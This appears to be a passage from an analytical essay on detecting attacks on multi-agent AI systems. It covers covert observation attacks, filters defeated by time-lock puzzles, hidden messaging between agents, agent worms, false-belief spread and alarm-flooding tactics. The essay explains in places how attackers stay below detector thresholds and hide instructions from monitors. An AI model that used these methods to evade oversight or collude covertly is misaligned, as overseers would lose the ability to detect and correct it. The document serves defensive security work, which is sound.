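Staying undetectable limits the attacker, but the attack still destroys five sixths of the victim's return. The limit is tighter when normal behaviour is less varied. If the two states were equally likely, the attacker could lie every time without changing the frequencies, so staying undetectable would not limit it at all. If the first state occurred only 1% of the time, the attacker could lie in at most 2% of rounds, because each false "second" has to be offset by a false "first". Similarly, a company that always buys the same brackets from the same three suppliers should leave less room for an undetectable attack than one whose orders are different every day.

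### Experiments with hidden attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested attacks of this kind on four simulated control tasks. In CartPole, a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright; in Pendulum, it swings a pendulum up and balances it; and in Hopper and HalfCheetah, it makes a jointed figure move forward. The attacker could alter the program's readings of its position and speed, but not the physical system.

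The researchers compared three kinds of attack. A conventional attack, SA-MDP, is designed to do as much damage as possible within a limit on how far it may change each reading. A learned hidden attack has the same limit and is also penalised for readings that the laws of motion would make unlikely. A perfect hidden attack has no such limit, and shows the victim a consistent but fictitious run of the task that responds to the victim's actions as the real one would. The victim had a published anomaly detector, which they set to flag 3% of normal runs. The table gives the victim's average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs the detector flagged.

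| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Learned hidden attack | Perfect hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged nearly every conventional attack, but it flagged hidden attacks at a rate within half a percentage point of the rate for normal runs. In CartPole, hidden attacks did almost as much damage as conventional ones. They did much less in Hopper, where the perfect hidden attack reduced the reward by less than a third.

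Making the victim more robust helped but didn't solve the problem. When the attacker could make only small changes to the readings, randomised smoothing improved the victim's performance under attack by 61% on average, and training against a simulated attacker improved it by 10%. When the attacker could make changes four times as large, the improvements fell to 15% and 8%.

Only the perfect attack is strictly undetectable. The learned attack evaded one detector, and Franzmeyer and colleagues had adjusted the attack to that detector's sensitivity. The detector flagged 0% of the 1,000 attacked HalfCheetah runs, but it flags 3.1% of normal runs, so it should have flagged about 31 if the attacked runs had looked like normal ones. They looked more normal than real ones. A test for excessive regularity might have exposed them, though an attacker who expected such a test could presumably add noise.

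People did no better than the detector. Ten graduate students watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and marked those in which the system seemed different from the one in an introductory video. They marked 81% of the clips with the conventional attack, 32% of those with the learned hidden attack and 34% of those with no attack. With so few participants and so many false alarms, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the hidden attack and no attack. It does show that the hidden attack was much harder to spot than the conventional one.

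None of this work involved language models. The mathematics still applies, because it covers any observations, including text, but the detection rates don't carry over. A simulated pendulum follows a few known equations, and the attacker had access to them and trained for four million steps. Nobody has comparable equations for the messages in a purchasing system, so an attacker would find it harder to imitate normal messages exactly. The defender would also find it harder to define what is normal, and business messages vary far more than the motion of a pendulum, which makes manipulation easier to hide. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the divergence was hard to estimate even in their setting, and a reliable estimate for free text is unlikely.

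### What the attacker has to control

The undetectable attack in the one-step game works because the victim has a single source of information and the attacker controls it. Suppose the victim gets a second reading of the state from a source the attacker can neither read nor alter, and this reading is right 90% of the time. Without an attack, the two readings disagree in 10% of rounds. Under the attack, the first reading is wrong two thirds of the time, so they disagree in

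2/3 · 0.9 + 1/3 · 0.1 = 63%

of rounds. If the victim raises an alarm after four or more disagreements in ten rounds, its false alarm rate is 1.3% and its miss rate is 3.4%.

Any lie makes the first reading match the second less well than it normally does, so no attack in this game remains undetectable, even if the attacker lies less often or in a different pattern. The second source can be fairly inaccurate, as long as it carries some information about the true state and the attacker cannot influence it.

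An attacker that can read the second source but not alter it can again deceive the victim to some extent. When the second reading happens to be wrong, the attacker can tell a matching lie. These lies make the two readings disagree less often, so the attacker also lies in some other rounds to keep the disagreement rate at 10%. A victim that continues to act on the first reading then earns 3/4 on average instead of 1, which is still much more than the 1/6 it earned when the attacker controlled the only source.

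For the manufacturer, a second source could be a weighing scale at the warehouse, a bank's record of who owns an account, or a testing laboratory that signs its own results. Without the signature, an attacker could forge the second reading along with the first. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise call for better protection of the channels through which a system observes the world, and suspect that software defences alone may not be enough.

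Checking that data are consistent is no substitute for such a source. Suppose the operator of a power grid measures the flow through two lines as well as their total, and raises an alarm if the numbers do not add up. An attacker who controls only the first line's meter will set off the alarm by changing its reading, but one who also controls the meter for the total can add 10 megawatts to both readings without setting it off.

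The same thing can happen in a grid of any size. Let **z** be the list of all meter readings, **x** the true state of the grid and H a matrix that describes how the readings depend on the state, so that **z** = H**x** plus some measurement noise. The operator estimates the state by finding the **x̂** that fits the readings best, and checks the misfit **z** − H**x̂**. If the attacker adds H**c** to the readings, for some **c** of its choice, the best estimate becomes **x̂** + **c**. The misfit is then

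(**z** + H**c**) − H(**x̂** + **c**) = **z** − H**x̂**,

exactly as before. The operator has a false picture of the grid, and the check cannot reveal it however small a misfit it tolerates. The attacker needs to know H and to control every meter that H**c** would change. If the operator secures enough meters to determine the state by themselves, any false **c** has to change at least one of them, and this attack becomes impossible. Similarly, a supplier's agent can easily send the manufacturer an order confirmation, a delivery note and an invoice that all agree about brackets that do not exist. Only a document from someone else, or the brackets themselves, would settle the matter.

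An attacker without full control has to keep its changes small. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested this on learned agents that manage electricity use and found that evading detection considerably limited how much the attacker could alter the agents' observations, and therefore the harm it could do. The altered observations could also be statistically distinguished from normal ones over a longer series, but detecting them from a few readings would require a very good model of normal observations.

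The harm a hidden attack could do also depended on the agent. On the paper's measure of harm, the attack raised electricity consumption by 0.025 for an agent that chose from a fixed set of actions, and by 0.104 and 0.085 for two agents that could choose any value in a range. It also raised the first agent's daily peaks less, but the first agent did slightly worse than one of the others on sudden changes in demand. These results modestly support giving agents a short list of permitted actions.

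### What the attacker has to know

The hidden attacks also require the attacker to know what normal behaviour looks like. A supplier knows its own past quotes, but may not know the manufacturer's other quotes, its stock or how often its agents query an invoice. Every wrong guess adds to the divergence from normal behaviour.

The error bound holds even for a defender who knows both P and Q exactly. A real defender has to estimate P from its records and usually does not know Q, because it does not know which attack to expect. Its detector will therefore do worse than the best the bound allows. This is one reason attacks that are detectable in theory often succeed in practice.

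A defender can make normal behaviour harder to imitate by adding something only the defender can predict. A grid operator might vary a generator's output slightly in a secret random pattern and check that the meters respond. An attacker that plays back recorded readings from an ordinary day would fail the check because the recording does not contain the pattern. The manufacturer could similarly send its research agent, from time to time, to a page whose contents the manufacturer already knows. If the summary is wrong, someone or something between the page and the planning agent has changed the information.

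Such a test works only while the attacker cannot tell it from ordinary activity. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' model, the attacker observes everything the victim does and can compute the right response, so varying the victim's actions would not help. The tests also make a generator slightly less efficient, because it has to follow a random pattern. They detect only tampering in transit, so a supplier who invents a load test will pass all of them.

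The attacker must also hide the harm. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim does not observe its actual reward during the attack. This assumption is essential in the one-step game because the right action always yields a nonzero reward, so a victim that saw a single reward of zero would know it had been deceived.

A manufacturer that pays for 10,000 brackets will notice if they do not arrive, although the money has gone by then. It may never notice that it paid too much. If manipulated listings lead its planning agent to pay $4.40 each for brackets that would otherwise have cost $4, the brackets arrive, the invoice matches the order and the accounts balance. To discover the loss, the manufacturer would need to know what it would have paid without the manipulation, and it has no record of that.

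So the second premise is most likely to hold when the defender has an authenticated source that the attacker cannot influence, normal behaviour is predictable, and losses become visible on their own. It is least likely to hold for an agent that learns about the world only through text other people wrote. The manufacturer can bring its payment agent closer to the first situation fairly cheaply, for example by verifying accounts with the bank. It can do much less for its research agent, whose job is to read suppliers' claims.

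### When finding the trace takes too much computing

An attack can also leave a trace that no detector can find with a practical amount of computation. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about filters that screen prompts before a language model reads them. Companies usually want such a filter to be much smaller and faster than the model it protects.

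The theorem states that for any varied enough source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of malicious prompts that can make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the malicious prompts from the innocent ones, and the malicious source takes about as long to write a prompt as the innocent one.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve, even for someone with many computers. The solution to the best-known one is the remainder left when a number is squared *t* times in succession and the result is divided by *n*, the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everybody else has to do all *t* squarings one after another.

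In the proof, the malicious source encrypts a harmful request so that only the solution to a puzzle unlocks it. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Language models use random digits to choose among likely next words, so the source can hide both in the word choices of an ordinary-looking text. The large model has time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter runs out of time before it can detect that a request exists.

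Unlike the undetectable attacks described above, this kind leaves evidence in the text, and a filter with enough time would find it. The KL divergence ignores computing time, so it can be large even though no fast filter works.

Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, no filter can recognise the malicious prompts in a realistic amount of computing time. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If the model instead has a public key that anyone can use, the same result holds as long as public-key encryption is secure.

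A further theorem covers filters that check a model's answers. For any model, there is another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and also that the harm is hard to recognise from the answer. Ball and colleagues point out that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. The code described earlier that searched answers for known secrets was such a filter.

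It is debatable how much these theorems should worry a company. They prove that some models exist that no fast filter can protect, but the model in the main proof is built to decode hidden puzzles, and there is no evidence that models in use today do this. Ball and colleagues concede that the behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed a theoretical edge case until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The warning is fair, but a few such cases do not show how often theoretical weaknesses become practical.

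A weaker version of this point does not depend on cryptography. A filter less capable than the model it protects will miss instructions that only the model can interpret, such as ones in a rare language or a simple code. The obvious remedy is a filter as capable as the model, which the main theorem does not rule out. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. This objection is less convincing for a multi-agent system. The manufacturer may fully trust neither of two capable models but still gain from having one check the other, provided that the same text does not fool both.

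Theorems by Ball and colleagues show that no fast filter can come with a guarantee for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that no filter outside a model can make it safe, but it still undermines a safety case that depends on a small classifier catching everything.

### Planning for attacks that nobody notices

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues sort attacks on multi-agent systems by how detectable they are. Some are obvious. Others become visible only when the defender combines signals from many agents, as when five agents each do something harmless on its own but their actions together amount to a theft. The last group is undetectable even if the defender can observe everything the agents exchange. For example, agents might hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text so well that passive reading would never reveal them.

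They therefore caution against relying only on detection and recommend adding hard limits to high-stakes systems, including on shared state and how agents may interact. Detectors are still useful alongside these limits, because one that catches conventional attacks nearly every time, as the detector in the control tasks did, forces attackers to use weaker or more elaborate methods. In Hopper, that alone preserved most of the victim's reward under the perfect hidden attack.

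Schroeder de Witt and colleagues leave a formal treatment of undetectable threats to forthcoming work. A shorter paper, *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, June 2026), examines a related problem, which is how much a defender gains by limiting the amount of confidential information a program can leak. For ordinary software, a smaller leak usually means less harm, because the program has no reason to leak the most damaging part first. A capable agent that shares some background knowledge with the recipient can choose what to leak, and a single bit may be enough to cause serious harm. For example, a supplier might gain more from learning whether the manufacturer has any other bidder, which takes one bit, than from seeing a year of old orders.

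According to Schroeder de Witt, a defender can still infer small harm from a small leak, but only if they can show that the sender is not strategic, that the two parties lack the common knowledge to agree on what matters, or that the leak is too small to convey even the most damaging fact. The first two are difficult to show for language models, which have learned from much the same text. The third is realistic when harm requires a long record, such as a full customer list, but not when a yes or no is enough to cause it.

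He also identifies a conflict between authentication and a test that overseers sometimes use, in which they pose as an accomplice to see whether agents respond. Agents that can authenticate one another can recognise the impostor and stay silent. Signatures that keep strangers out of the purchasing system could therefore also prevent its auditors from testing it this way. The manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by holding its own agents' keys, but it would not have the keys of the supplier's agent or any keys that agents agree on in secret.

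He concludes that designers may have to limit the harm directly, because they cannot count on limiting the information. The same applies to the false account changes that raised the rate from 1% to 1.1%. A detector that counts changes would need many thousands of orders to notice the increase, whereas requiring the bank to confirm the owner of every new account would stop the first false change.

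## False alarms, delay and the response to an alarm

Even when a detector can find an attack's trace, the alarm has to come in time to act on, which is the third premise of the argument for detection. Someone also has to believe the alarm, which is hard when almost all alarms are false.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the agents in a large purchasing network exchange a million messages a day, and attackers manipulate ten of them. A detector with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 9.5 of the ten on average. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 messages, about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

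In general, if a share *b* of all messages is manipulated, *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When manipulation is rare, catching more of it barely changes the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught every manipulated message would raise 10 real alarms a day instead of 9.5, along with the same 10,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.00095%, or one in 105,000 honest messages. The CAITLYN rules described earlier began with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, which would mean 4,000 false alarms a day in this network.

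The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare an event is when judging whether it has happened. In 2000, Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example was a small office network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. Nobody had yet run experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so Axelsson turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most people would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

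A defender can improve these odds by checking each alarm again. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, about 100 false alarms and 9 real ones remain. A third such detector leaves one false alarm and 8.6 real ones, but the three together miss 14% of attacks, compared with 5% for the first alone. Language models could do these checks cheaply, but the gain shrinks quickly if they share the first detector's weaknesses.

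Watching fewer and riskier events also helps. The manufacturer could run its detector only on first payments to new accounts. If one such payment in a hundred were fraudulent, about half the alarms would be correct, even with the original detector's 1% false alarm rate.

### How long detection takes

A detector can also avoid false alarms by waiting for more evidence. The standard way to do this is the CUSUM procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed:

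1. For each message *x*, compute ln(Q(*x*)/P(*x*)), where Q(*x*) is the message's probability under the attack and P(*x*) its probability without one.
2. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Honest messages push the total down on average and manipulated ones push it up. A higher threshold therefore means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied this trade-off with factory quality control in mind. If γ is the average number of messages between false alarms, his result for the expected delay is

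delay ≈ ln γ / KL(Q‖P).

The KL divergence here is an average over manipulated messages, whereas the earlier version averaged over normal ones, but the two are nearly equal for subtle attacks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each message adds, on average, evidence equal to this divergence, and that the detector stops once it has collected ln γ. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, says he defined delay for the worst case because no procedure is the fastest for every possible start time of an attack.

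With one false alarm per million messages, ln γ is 13.8, so the expected delay is about 138 messages at a divergence of 0.1 and 13,800 at 0.001. For an agent that sends 1,000 messages a day, those delays are a little over three hours and about two weeks.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) show in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that Lorden's formula needs correcting when the divergence, *D*, is very small. Their version, ln(γ*D*)/*D*, gives a delay of about 6,900 messages at *D* = 0.001, or one week instead of the two given by Lorden's formula.

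Tolerating many more false alarms speeds up detection only modestly. By Lorden's formula, allowing one false alarm per thousand messages instead of one per million halves the delay but produces a thousand times as many false alarms.

Subtle attacks also tend to bring in more money in total. Suppose honest quotes for a bracket follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and a dishonest supplier adds a fixed amount to every quote. Adding 4.5 cents produces a divergence of 0.1, and adding 0.45 cents produces 0.001. If every quote leads to an order for 10,000 brackets, the larger overcharge brings in about $450 an order for 138 orders, or $62,000. The smaller one brings in $45 an order for 6,900 orders, or $310,000, but at ten orders a day this takes almost two years.

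An attacker who knows how often the defender tolerates a false alarm can stay hidden even longer. Ramtin and colleagues prove that if the attacker keeps the divergence proportional to 1/γ, the delay grows in proportion to γ rather than its logarithm. With one false alarm per million messages and a divergence of one millionth, their formula gives a delay of about 460,000 messages. False alarms are then nearly half as frequent as true ones, even during an attack.

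Like the earlier error bound, these formulas are too favourable to the defender because they assume that the detector knows both distributions. They also assume that the messages are independent and that the attack continues, but a thief who needs only one forged invoice would not send the 138 messages.

### How fast falsehoods and infections spread

While the detector collects evidence, agents pass on what they have read. Self-copying instructions, called agent worms, first appeared in 2024. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes two of these first worms: Morris II, which leaked data as it spread between email assistants, and Prompt Infection, which spread among agents within one system.

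In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a widely used agent software, on an isolated network. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the victim's settings, ran after a restart and passed itself on. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. In a further 90 trials, no agent removed the infection over five restarts.

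Zhang and colleagues then projected the worm's spread through 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. With the most vulnerable model, infections approached their peak within seven or eight cycles. The researchers expect real outbreaks to be slower, since people may notice odd requests and agents also have other messages to process. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the rates may not apply to those companies' models.

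A false claim can spread without a worm. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one agent that promoted an invented claim among five honest ones. For ten rounds the agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched a simulated web to which they could add articles. When asked directly, without other agents, the ten models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds, the honest agents' acceptance rate was between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom. It averaged 40% for Claude Opus 5 and 50% for GPT-5.5. The claims were about things that do not exist, so the simulated web's original pages did not mention them, and every article the agents added supported them. Agents would presumably accept a false claim about a well-documented supplier less often.

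The speed of this spread is a problem for any detector that waits. Some claims convinced all the honest agents immediately. With the Qwen models, the others took 3.7 to 5.1 rounds on average to convince the last agent they won over, depending on the network. Six agents send about 30 messages in five rounds. To raise an alarm within 30 messages at one false alarm per million, a detector would need a divergence of 0.46 per message, which few competent lies would produce. That is roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 94% of the time.

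*Believed but Not Said* (2026) found a similar pace in group discussions that included attackers. In five of six models, half of the eventual infections occurred within one round, and about 80% by the fourth. The experiment measured infection by the agents' private answers. Their public messages revealed only about a third of the infected turns, so a monitor that reads messages detects infection late and misses most infected turns. The paper recommends monitoring private answers instead, which the manufacturer could do for its own agents but not for a supplier's.

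Other experiments found agents harder to convince. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents adopted misinformation in 10% to 32% of cases across three models and three sets of tasks, less often than they adopted their peers' other answers. The rate rose to 60% in one setting where the misinformation was a plain false fact. The model in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) may help explain such differences. In it, agents take up a falsehood from those they listen to and lose it through forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. The falsehood spreads when agents take it up faster than they lose it.

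The spread of an error also depends on where it starts. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), errors from well-connected agents spread faster and further, while errors from agents at the edge of the network often did not spread. The manufacturer therefore has more reason to watch its planning agent and shared memory than to watch an agent that only reports delivery dates.

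### What each response costs

The mildest response is to hold the suspicious message until someone or something has checked it. If one alarm in 1,050 is real and each real one would cost $40,000, holding a flagged payment saves $38 on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. A detector can therefore be useful despite a low base rate, as long as its automatic responses are not expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks, where acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring alarms defeats the purpose of having them.

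A person can find out things by calling the supplier, for instance, that no detector has in its data. But if each check takes five minutes, 10,000 alarms take more than 800 hours, a day's work for about 100 people. Even small demands on people's time can be too much. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving the agent's commands and then downgraded the software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that a fast-moving infection can spread from agent to agent before people can respond manually.

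Isolating an agent by cutting its outgoing channels is faster, but its old messages remain in other agents' memories. Yu and colleagues silenced the agent behind the false claim at round five. By round ten, the honest agents' acceptance of the claim had changed by less than one percentage point.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) obtained a similar result with 30 simulated agents. They gradually increased the number of agents that would never give up a claim, then reduced it to zero. Once the whole group believed the claim, the belief persisted without any of those agents, so a consensus was far harder to remove than to establish. The effect was strongest for implausible claims, which needed the most such agents to become established but none to persist. Both experiments on persistence used small models,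 so larger ones might recover better.

Isolation also depends on finding a compromised agent, and there may not be one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that when a falsehood spreads as a belief, every agent that repeats it may be working normally. If software isolates the manufacturer's research agent anyway, purchasing stops until somebody restores the connection.

The defender can remove what an attacker has left behind by restoring the system's memory and settings from an earlier copy. This requires knowing when the attack began. If detection took two weeks, the manufacturer has to either discard two weeks of honest updates along with the false ones or sort them. Sorting is much easier with provenance records, which *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends along with cross-checks between agents and regular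 cleaning of their memories. *INFA-Guard* silences attackers but restores the agents they have infected to a harmless state.

Where a rollback is impossible, the defender can try to correct the falsehood. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 84.4% of honest agents accepted the false claim at the end if there was no correction. Adding rebuttal articles to the simulated web reduced this share to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every honest agent reduced it to 27.8%.

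Cleaned agents can also catch the infection again. In the projection by Zhang and colleagues, the share of infected agents settles at

1 − ln(1/(1 − *c*)) / ln(1 + *ks*),

where *c* is the share of infected agents that operators clean in each cycle, *k* the number of contacts and *s* the attack's success rate. With five contacts, cleaning half of the infected agents every cycle still leaves between 37% and 58% of all agents infected, depending on the model. By the same formula, the outbreak dies out only if operators clean more than 67% per cycle for the most resistant model, or 81% for the least. The projection assumes that a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before, so operators would do better to close the route of infection first.

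### Harm that can be undone and harm that can only be contained

A response comes in time if detection and reaction are both finished before the harm becomes final. The manufacturer can cancel a payment order scheduled for Friday, correct a false entry in its shared memory, or reset an infected agent. It usually cannot recover money that a thief has already withdrawn, and it cannot make a competitor forget a price list. In such cases a defender can only contain the damage, for example by blocking further payments or replacing passwords that leaked with the list.

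The same attack often causes both kinds of harm. Correcting a supplier's bank details in the shared memory takes a minute, but it doesn't reverse the payments that went out while the false details were there. A false load-test result for a bracket becomes dangerous only once a customer has built the brackets into a bridge.

Designers can move some harm from one group to the other by building in a wait. If the manufacturer held every first payment to a new account for three days, an alarm after three hours would come in time, though an alarm after two weeks would not. Suppliers would be paid later, and some would ask for a higher price in return. No comparable wait exists for confidential information, which the owner no longer controls once an agent sends it. The premise that alarms come in time is therefore reasonable for payments and orders that the system can hold, but weak for leaks and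 for false beliefs that reach most agents within a few rounds.

### Alarms that an attacker provokes

Attackers can also exploit an automatic response to get honest agents excluded. For example, a supplier could plant suspicious text where an honest rival's agent will read and repeat it. If the manufacturer's detector flags that agent, the manufacturer's software will then shut the rival out. Graph detectors seem especially vulnerable, because they give honest agents that relay poisoned content nearly the same scores as attackers. An attacker who controls several agents can also mislead detectors that look for the agent least like the others, by making an honest agent look like the exception.

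Excluding honest agents can also change the result of a vote. If seven agents decide by majority and an attacker controls three, the four honest agents win. If the attacker gets two of the honest agents excluded, its three agents outvote the remaining two.

An attacker may instead trigger false alarms deliberately, so that staff are less likely to check a real one. If staff can check 100 alarms a day and an attacker triggers 900 extra ones, a real alarm has only about a one-in-ten chance of being checked that day. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

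The manufacturer can make this harder by blocking the suspicious message rather than its sender, and by requiring signed evidence before it excludes anyone. Signed evidence does not help if the honest supplier's own agent repeats the planted text. The manufacturer can also let every exclusion expire unless a person confirms it, and limit how many agents its software can exclude automatically. All of these precautions give a real attacker more time. The manufacturer can't easily use published false alarm rates to decide how much extra time to accept, because researchers usually measure those rates on ordinary traffic, whereas here the attacker chooses the traffic.

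### What detection is good for besides stopping an attack

An alarm that comes too late to protect one order can still protect later ones. Suppliers might gain $4,000 by overcharging but lose $100,000 in future business if the manufacturer found out. Overcharging would be unprofitable for them if the chance of discovery exceeded 4%, so even a detector that misses nine in ten such cases could deter them. The threat of lost business works only if someone investigates the alarm and can show that it was not false. It works less well if the manufacturer punishes honest suppliers almost as often as dishonest ones.

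Detection also helps establish who did what. An alarm gives investigators a starting point in the signed logs, from which they can trace the suspect information back to its source and forward to every decision that relied on it. Without an alarm, the manufacturer would not know which supplier to confront or how far to roll back its memory.

Some attacks are discovered only because somebody looked into an odd result. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation which found that paid services had filled the web with articles about a nonexistent smart wristband, and that several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. Detectors that flag anything unusual can also reveal attacks for which nobody has written a rule, although Axelsson notes that an attacker may gradually train such a detector to accept the attack as normal.

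The most lasting benefit may be that designers learn what to prevent. Zhang and colleagues examined infected agents and found that restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the worm's harmful actions but not its spread. A sandbox, which keeps an agent from permanently changing its own settings, stopped the spread in every test. OpenClaw already included a sandbox, but none of the 50 public backup and live configurations they found had it switched on.

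## Assessing the risk that remains

After setting up its defences, the manufacturer has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. Two estimates help with this decision. The expected loss is the average yearly cost of attacks like those already known, and the worst case is the most damage an attacker could do if nobody noticed. They need separate calculations because a measure can reduce one without changing the other. For example, a better detector lowers the expected loss but not the worst case, which already assumes that the detector has missed the attack.

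### The expected loss

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to trick the purchasing system into small false payments. Prevention stops 95% of them, which leaves 50. Detection catches 80% of those in time, so ten succeed. If each costs $500, the expected loss is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × $500 = $5,000 a year.

This figure is useful for comparing defences. A detector that caught 90% would halve the loss, so it would be worth up to $2,500 a year more than the present one, less the cost of any extra false alarms. But the figure could easily be wrong, because none of the four numbers is known accurately and some depend on one another.

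The number of attempts is especially hard to estimate. Reid and colleagues note that public databases record AI incidents only once the harm is public, and that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose other failures. The number also depends on how profitable the attacks are. Here an attempt earns $5 on average, so if software can make one for a few cents, attackers have a strong incentive to make more. At 10,000 attempts a year, the annual loss would be $50,000, even though the defences worked as well as before.

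An average cost per theft can also hide a rare theft that costs far more. Suppose one theft in 100 costs $40,000, the price of a full bracket order, and the others cost $500. The average is then $895, and with ten thefts a year the expected loss is $8,950 a year. But the expensive theft happens only about once a decade, so the manufacturer's records for a typical year would show a loss of about $5,000. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite research which found that people who judge by experience tend to underweight rare events, because the few cases they remember seldom include one.

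### Whether the layers fail together

The detector's 80% success rate has to apply to attacks that got past prevention, but testing the detector alone measures its success on attacks in general. If prevention misses 5% of all attacks and the detector misses 20% of all attacks, the share that gets past both could be anything from zero, if the detector catches everything prevention misses, to 5%, if it catches none of it. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. The two test results are therefore compatible with any loss from zero to $25,000 a year.

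Prevention tends to remove the most conspicuous attacks, so the detector will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain. If it caught only 40%, 30 attacks would succeed and the loss would be $15,000.

Paul and Nandy's test of four combined defences suggests that assuming the defences work independently can overestimate or underestimate the remaining risk. Multiplying the defences' separate effects predicts a success rate of 6.2% for attacks through user input, but the measured rate was 3.8%. For attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, the prediction is 1.3% and the measured rate was 3.4%. Paul and Nandy measured the overall rate of 4.2% with all the defences running, so it does not rely on this assumption, but it applies only to their fixed set of attacks.

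Layers made of language models are particularly likely to fail together. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. This is a good reason not to count a second model as a fully independent layer, although the study did not measure how often one attack fools two models.

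An adaptive attacker distorts the estimate more, because it looks for an attack that passes both layers and then reuses it. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts are unplanned and succeed 1% of the time, and the other 100 come from an attacker who has found such an attack. Nine of the unplanned attempts and all 100 of the attacker's then succeed, which raises the loss to $54,500. The manufacturer would probably notice and close the gap before the hundredth theft, but the expected-loss formula does not show how soon.

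Testing the layers together, against attackers who know about all of them, gives a more realistic rate. The people who approve payments are also a layer. Reid and colleagues suggest a way to test them by inserting known failures into the approval queue and comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time.

### What a test without failures shows

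Suppose the manufacturer tests its complete defence with 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attacks are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test rules out only success rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. If none of *n* attacks succeeds, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

The expected-loss calculation assumed that 1% of attacks succeed, which would mean ten thefts a year, and this perfect result does not rule out that rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 attacks without a success.

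*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The tested design uses software outside the model to block combinations of actions that would allow data theft, even if each action is harmless by itself. None of the 544 data-theft attacks in the public benchmark InjecAgent succeeded. By the formula, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as 0.55%.

The fixed rules also give reason for confidence because they do not depend on the model resisting an attack. The paper also proves properties of the design under stated assumptions. But on another benchmark, attacks involving two types of tool got through because the system had misclassified their actions. With fixed rules, the remaining doubt is therefore less about the model and more about the labels the rules rely on. The design also completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks in interactive use. The paper's author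 discloses ties to several industry security groups.

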